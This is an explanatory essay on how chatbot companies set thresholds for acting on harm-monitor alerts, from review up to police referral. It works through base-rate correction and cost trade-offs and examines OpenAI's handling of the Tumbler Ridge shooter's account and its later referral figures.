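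Suppose a monitor trained on a balanced sample gives a conversation a 95% chance of being harmful, or odds of 19 to 1. The odds of harm were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 9,999 in deployment, so the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, a probability of 0.19%. If the company trusted the 95% figure, it might suspend the user, although the conversation is almost certainly harmless. The conversation is still worth reviewing, because 0.19% is above the 0.1% break-even for a review. That break-even corresponds to a score of about 91% from this monitor.

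Small differences between scores near the top of the scale become large after correction. A score of 99.9% becomes 9.1%, and a score of 99.99% becomes 50%. A monitor that rounds its scores to whole percentages would report both as 100%.

Elkan states that the correction assumes the same kinds of harmful and harmless cases as in training, with only their proportions changed. That assumption fails if the harmless training examples were mostly recipes and real users also ask about chemistry homework. The company then has to check the probabilities on its own traffic, which takes a lot of reading when harm is rare.

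### A threshold for each response

A company has more options than full human review or doing nothing. It can set a low threshold for responses that impose little burden and a high one for those that could ruin an innocent person's life. The following figures are invented and assume that missing a case is as bad as having to do 1,000 reviews.

| Response | Cost, in reviews | Chance of preventing the harm | Break-even probability |
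|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation for later checks | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Send it to a second model | 0.02 | 40% | 0.005% |
| Give a gentler or more cautious reply | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Human review | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 40% | 20% |
| Report the user to the authorities | 500 | 50% | 50% |

The calculation is slightly different for the last two rows, because a reviewer spends three minutes on every alert, true or false, but a suspension counts here as a loss only if the user is harmless. Dividing the loss by the expected benefit therefore gives the break-even odds instead of the break-even probability. For suspension, the odds are 100 to 400, which is a probability of 20%.

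In the example's traffic, these thresholds would send conversations in the first three rows to reviewers. Conversations in the fourth row would go to a second model and get a gentler reply, and the remaining 979,921 would trigger no action.

The conversations in the first row have a 29% chance of being harmful, which is high enough under these thresholds for the company to suspend all 140 users immediately. But 100 of the conversations are harmless, and a review does far less harm than a wrongful suspension. If reviewers confirm 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, they will confirm 38 harmful conversations and 5 harmless ones, so a confirmed case will have an 88% chance of being harmful. A company should therefore use less harmful responses, such as review, to gather evidence before it considers severe ones.

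The right threshold for a given response can also depend on the person's circumstances. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a doctor might require a higher risk of suicide before admitting a patient who has good support from family and friends. A chatbot company rarely knows this much about its users, which is a reason to be cautious about severe responses.

### Harms that nobody can price

The expected-cost rule requires a number for the loss from a missed case, and critics object that no such number exists for a suicide or a terrorist attack. According to the radiotherapy paper *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, the gain from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

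Every threshold implies a judgment about how many reviews a missed case is worth, even if the company never states it. If review always prevents the harm and a company reviews only cases with a probability of at least 0.1%, it is treating a missed case as worth about 1,000 reviews. Stating the figure at least lets other people dispute it. The company can then do a sensitivity analysis by repeating the calculation over a range of plausible figures. In the comparison of the two monitors, the choice depended only on whether a miss is worse than 330 false alerts, and people with quite different values might agree on that.

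Sensitivity analysis is less helpful when plausible inputs give different answers. In the first example, raising the chance of preventing harm from 35% to 100% increased the number of conversations worth reading from 500 to 20,079. A company that doesn't know how well its interventions work could defend almost any threshold in that range.

When harms are catastrophic, weighing costs can lead to reviewing every conversation. In the example, reviewers would have to read about 196,000 of the lowest-scoring conversations to find one harmful one, which would take about 9,800 hours and cost $294,000 at $30 an hour. If each harmful conversation would lead to a death that review could prevent, many people would think this worth paying, and strangers would then read all 1,000,000 private conversations every day. The calculation leaves out users' loss of privacy, which is as hard to price as the deaths.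 The probabilities are also least reliable for the lowest-scoring conversations. For catastrophic harms, a company might reasonably choose a cap or a staffing level by judgment and use the cost calculation only as a check.

Some harms are disputed as well as hard to quantify. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot that encourages a user to leave a partner has done any harm. A sensitivity analysis can show how much the threshold depends on the answer, but someone still has to decide whether to count such cases as harmful.

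### Who bears the false alarms

Adding up the harms of false alarms and missed events also hides who suffers them. A man deciding on a prostate biopsy would himself suffer from either an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer, so his doctor can ask which he fears more. When a company monitors for planned violence, a crime novelist may be wrongly flagged in order to protect possible victims. The company pays the reviewers and may care more about bad publicity than about either group.

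Formal cost measures can leave out the harm to people who are wrongly flagged. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes one for intrusion detection that includes only the cost of running the system and the damage from attacks it misses. An equivalent measure for a chatbot company would not count the time and privacy that wrongly flagged users lose.

An acceptable average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. In Gao's study, one monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the workplace messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are weak evidence of a pattern, but false alarms could also be concentrated among people who write in a particular language or work in a particular profession.

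A company could apply the cap to each group separately, so that even the worst-affected group stays below it. This would be fairer, but it requires much more data. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.008% in each of ten groups, the company would need about 375,000 harmless conversations in total, even if the monitor flagged none of them. It would also have to know which group each user belongs to, and collecting that information may itself be intrusive.

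Publishing the thresholds would let users and possible victims challenge how the company weighs false alarms against missed harms. The company could state the break-even probability for each response, the number of alerts and the share that reviewers confirmed. It needn't publish the exact score cutoffs, which could help attackers stay just below them. But users can't effectively challenge a 20% threshold for suspension unless they can check that the probabilities are calibrated.

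Appeals let wrongly flagged users challenge mistakes, and successful ones show the company where its monitor fails. But users can't appeal a response they don't notice, such as a stranger reading their conversation, and a police visit may cause harm before any appeal begins. Appeals also reveal only false positives, because the victim of an attack that the monitor missed has no decision to appeal. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to appeals alone will therefore tend to raise it too far.

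Independent auditors could check for both kinds of error by sampling alerts just above the threshold and conversations just below it. They could also compare false positive rates between groups. They could usefully draw on Gao's procedure by fixing the threshold before the test, running the test once, and setting no threshold where there are too few cases to support one. But auditors would also have to read private conversations, and their results could be out of date after the next release of the monitor. They could establish whether a company kept to its stated threshold, but how many innocent people to flag for each harm prevented would remain a moral and political choice.

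## How have AI companies decided which users to report to the police?

Reporting a user to the police is the most serious response a chatbot company can make to an alert. The most scrutinized decision has been OpenAI's choice not to report a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two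 people at her family's home and six at a secondary school, then killed herself.

In this case, the monitor successfully picked out one account among hundreds of millions for human review, and the reviewers recognised a violation and banned the user. The company then failed to report the user to the police because it applied a higher threshold to reporting than to banning. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed that decision.

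Accounts differ on who at OpenAI decided not to alert the police. Some reviewers recommended a report and the company's leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and advised alerting the police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations, rejected the advice. OpenAI denies the claims, according to the same story. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, has since told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgment calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

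OpenAI may have failed to follow its own standard if the plaintiffs are right, but if OpenAI's account is right, the problem was the standard. A rule that required imminent danger could have excluded the case even if applied correctly, because the attack was more than seven months away.

The ban also made Van Rootselaar harder to monitor. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's automated system for catching banned users who return did not detect it. This failure was separate from the decision about whether to report her to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company found the account only after the police had released Van Rootselaar's name. Conversations on that account might have given reviewers newer evidence and a second chance to decide whether to report her.

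### The argument inside OpenAI

Before the shooting, OpenAI's staff were arguing about which users to report to the police. Mint, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. The company typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year. Its investigators wanted far more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. The company also warned that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

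OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours with ChatGPT role-playing an attack on his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since.

The best argument for more referrals is that the police can find out things the company can't. OpenAI had the conversations about guns, and officers had already visited the Van Rootselaar home several times over mental health concerns. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of harm, so a report too weak to justify a visit on its own might justify one once officers have checked their records. The police would then act as another stage in the cascade, but only if they check before visiting, which a company can't guarantee.

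The lawyers worry about wrongful visits, and Leyton-Brown, the computer scientist, similarly expects stricter reporting to produce more wrongful flags. More referrals might also make monitoring less effective, because people who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. A calm reply could have steered some of them towards help. In 2025, OpenAI chose to direct suicidal users to professional help instead of reporting them to the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

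### A looser standard and many more referrals

After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety executives to Ottawa. He called the reports about the company's deliberations "deeply disturbing", according to Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. In her letter, sent two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported to the police. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

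By this account, OpenAI loosened its criteria before the ministers intervened. Reporters asked exactly when, but the company did not say, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. After the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

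OpenAI's published standard for reporting users to the police still requires an "imminent and credible risk", according to its April 2026 statement on community safety. But reviewers now need less evidence to conclude that such a risk exists, so the threshold is lower even though its wording has barely changed.

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year is about four to eight a quarter, so referrals have risen to roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. User growth can explain only a small part of this increase. The looser criteria probably explain much more, and OpenAI may also have become better at finding dangerous users. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed sources and the two figures may not count the same things.

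OpenAI has also announced milder responses. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents whose accounts are linked to their child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake does far less harm than prompting a police visit. These measures might have interrupted the Texas teenager's role-play, though a determined user could continue with another chatbot.

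ChatGPT will also give every user less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. That rule doesn't depend on identifying dangerous users, so it can't single out an innocent person as a suspect. But people with legitimate questions, such as historians and journalists, will get less detail too.

Companies report child abuse far more often than planned violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of police referrals over violence. The evidence Anthropic sent to the centre also concerned child abuse. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, but referring a user over planned violence requires a forecast, and forecasts of individual violence have low precision.

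### What the number of referrals leaves out

Two companies could each report 200 users in a quarter and have very different records. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 200 | 200 |
| Reported users who were planning violence | 100 | 2 |
| Other users who were planning violence | 20 | 198 |
| Precision of reports | 50% | 1% |
| Recall | 83% | 1% |

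OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals doesn't show how many were false alarms. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not say where the referrals went or what came of them, published no earlier total and gave outsiders no way to verify the count. OpenAI also did not say how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had banned or paused.

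The number of accounts flagged and reviewed would show how OpenAI arrives at its referrals. If reviewers chose the 200 from 400 flagged accounts, the monitor's threshold would have to be very high, and many dangerous users might never reach a reviewer. If they chose them from 200,000, they would decide against a report 99.9% of the time, and reviewers who rarely see a case worth reporting are more likely to overlook one.

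The outcomes of referrals are harder to interpret than they look. OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as support. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes both reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

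The police may have saved the boy's life, or they may have held an innocent man for nearly two months. An arrest shows that the police took a report seriously, but not that the user would have attacked anyone. The dates put the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and the case can't be one of the 200.

The other news report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Head Topics says the 200 referrals involved credible and imminent attack planning, but cyberstalking doesn't obviously fit that description. A useful count would separate planned mass attacks from threats against one person, because their base rates and possible harms are very different.

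Referral counts also leave out violent users whom the monitor never flagged. The British inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport reviewed more than 30 cases in which attackers allegedly used AI to help plan mass-casualty attacks. The companies could search their records for each attacker and publish how many they had flagged, reviewed and reported beforehand, which would give a rough estimate of recall at each stage. The estimate might be too high because it would leave out attackers whose use of AI nobody discovered.

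OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It promises anonymised examples and "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of bans, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

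### Why one missed case can't set the threshold

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows that at least one user below OpenAI's threshold for reporting to the police was dangerous. Whether the threshold was too high also depends on how many other users looked equally dangerous at the time. Suppose 1,000 accounts a year alarm reviewers as much as Van Rootselaar's did, and one of those users goes on to kill. With a threshold low enough to catch that user, OpenAI would also report 999 people who would never have attacked anyone. If only 20 accounts were that alarming, it would report 19 such people.

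A report also might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew the household, and nobody knows what they would have done with OpenAI's information. If reporting an attacker prevented the attack one time in five, the company in the first example would make 5,000 reports over five years to prevent one attack. Many people would still accept that if most reports led only to a check of police records, but they might not if each one brought armed officers to a family's home.

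Some OpenAI employees wanted to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen, so the critics have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. Its strength depends on how many other users the same employees wanted to report. Their judgment was remarkably good if they recommended ten reports and one of those users became a killer, but one correct prediction among thousands would be weak support for their threshold. OpenAI presumably has these recommendations on file and could count them.

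Hindsight is just as misleading when nothing happens. The Texas teenager apparently hurt no one, but that doesn't prove OpenAI was right not to report him to the police. From the published descriptions, his pictures with a gun and his map of the school look at least as alarming as anything known about Van Rootselaar's conversations. A reporting threshold that covered her case would probably cover his too. Given what the company knew at the time, it might have been right to report both users, even though only one is known to have hurt anyone.

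O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now report the account is hard to test because everyone at the company knows how the case ended. A fairer test would mix the account, with names and identifying details removed, into several hundred others that the monitor flagged in 2025. Outside reviewers who don't recognise the case would apply the new criteria to all of them. The result would show whether they would report this user and how many others they would report.

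### Lawsuits and a possible duty to report

Courts mostly hear about the cases that companies missed. By September 2026, OpenAI faced 30 new lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and more than 50 consumer-harm suits in all (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). British Columbia has sued the company in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without those conversations, outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was in June 2025. Attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan violence, according to The Indian Express.

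Someone whom the police visit by mistake may never learn that a chatbot company reported them, and is much less likely to sue. The lawsuits therefore give OpenAI a strong reason to report more people. Reporting more may be right after years of 15 to 30 referrals, but OpenAI would face the same pressure if its threshold for reporting were already too low.

When the Tumbler Ridge case became public, Canadian privacy law allowed companies to tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm but did not require them to (Global News, *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry professor at McGill University, saw a risk in letting AI developers decide for themselves what counts as an appropriate safety framework. Marc Miller, the minister working on an online safety bill that would cover AI platforms, said legislation was needed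 but did not want to tie it to this one case.

A legal duty to report would take part of the decision away from companies, and legislators would have to define the threshold for reporting. If the law punished only failures to report, companies would protect themselves by reporting every doubtful case. The police would then have to handle the false alarms, and might start to ignore them. A better law would also require companies to publish how many accounts they flag, review and report, and require the police to record what they find. The police would need to publish only totals, such as how many reports led to no concern, an offer of help or a criminal charge, without naming anyone.
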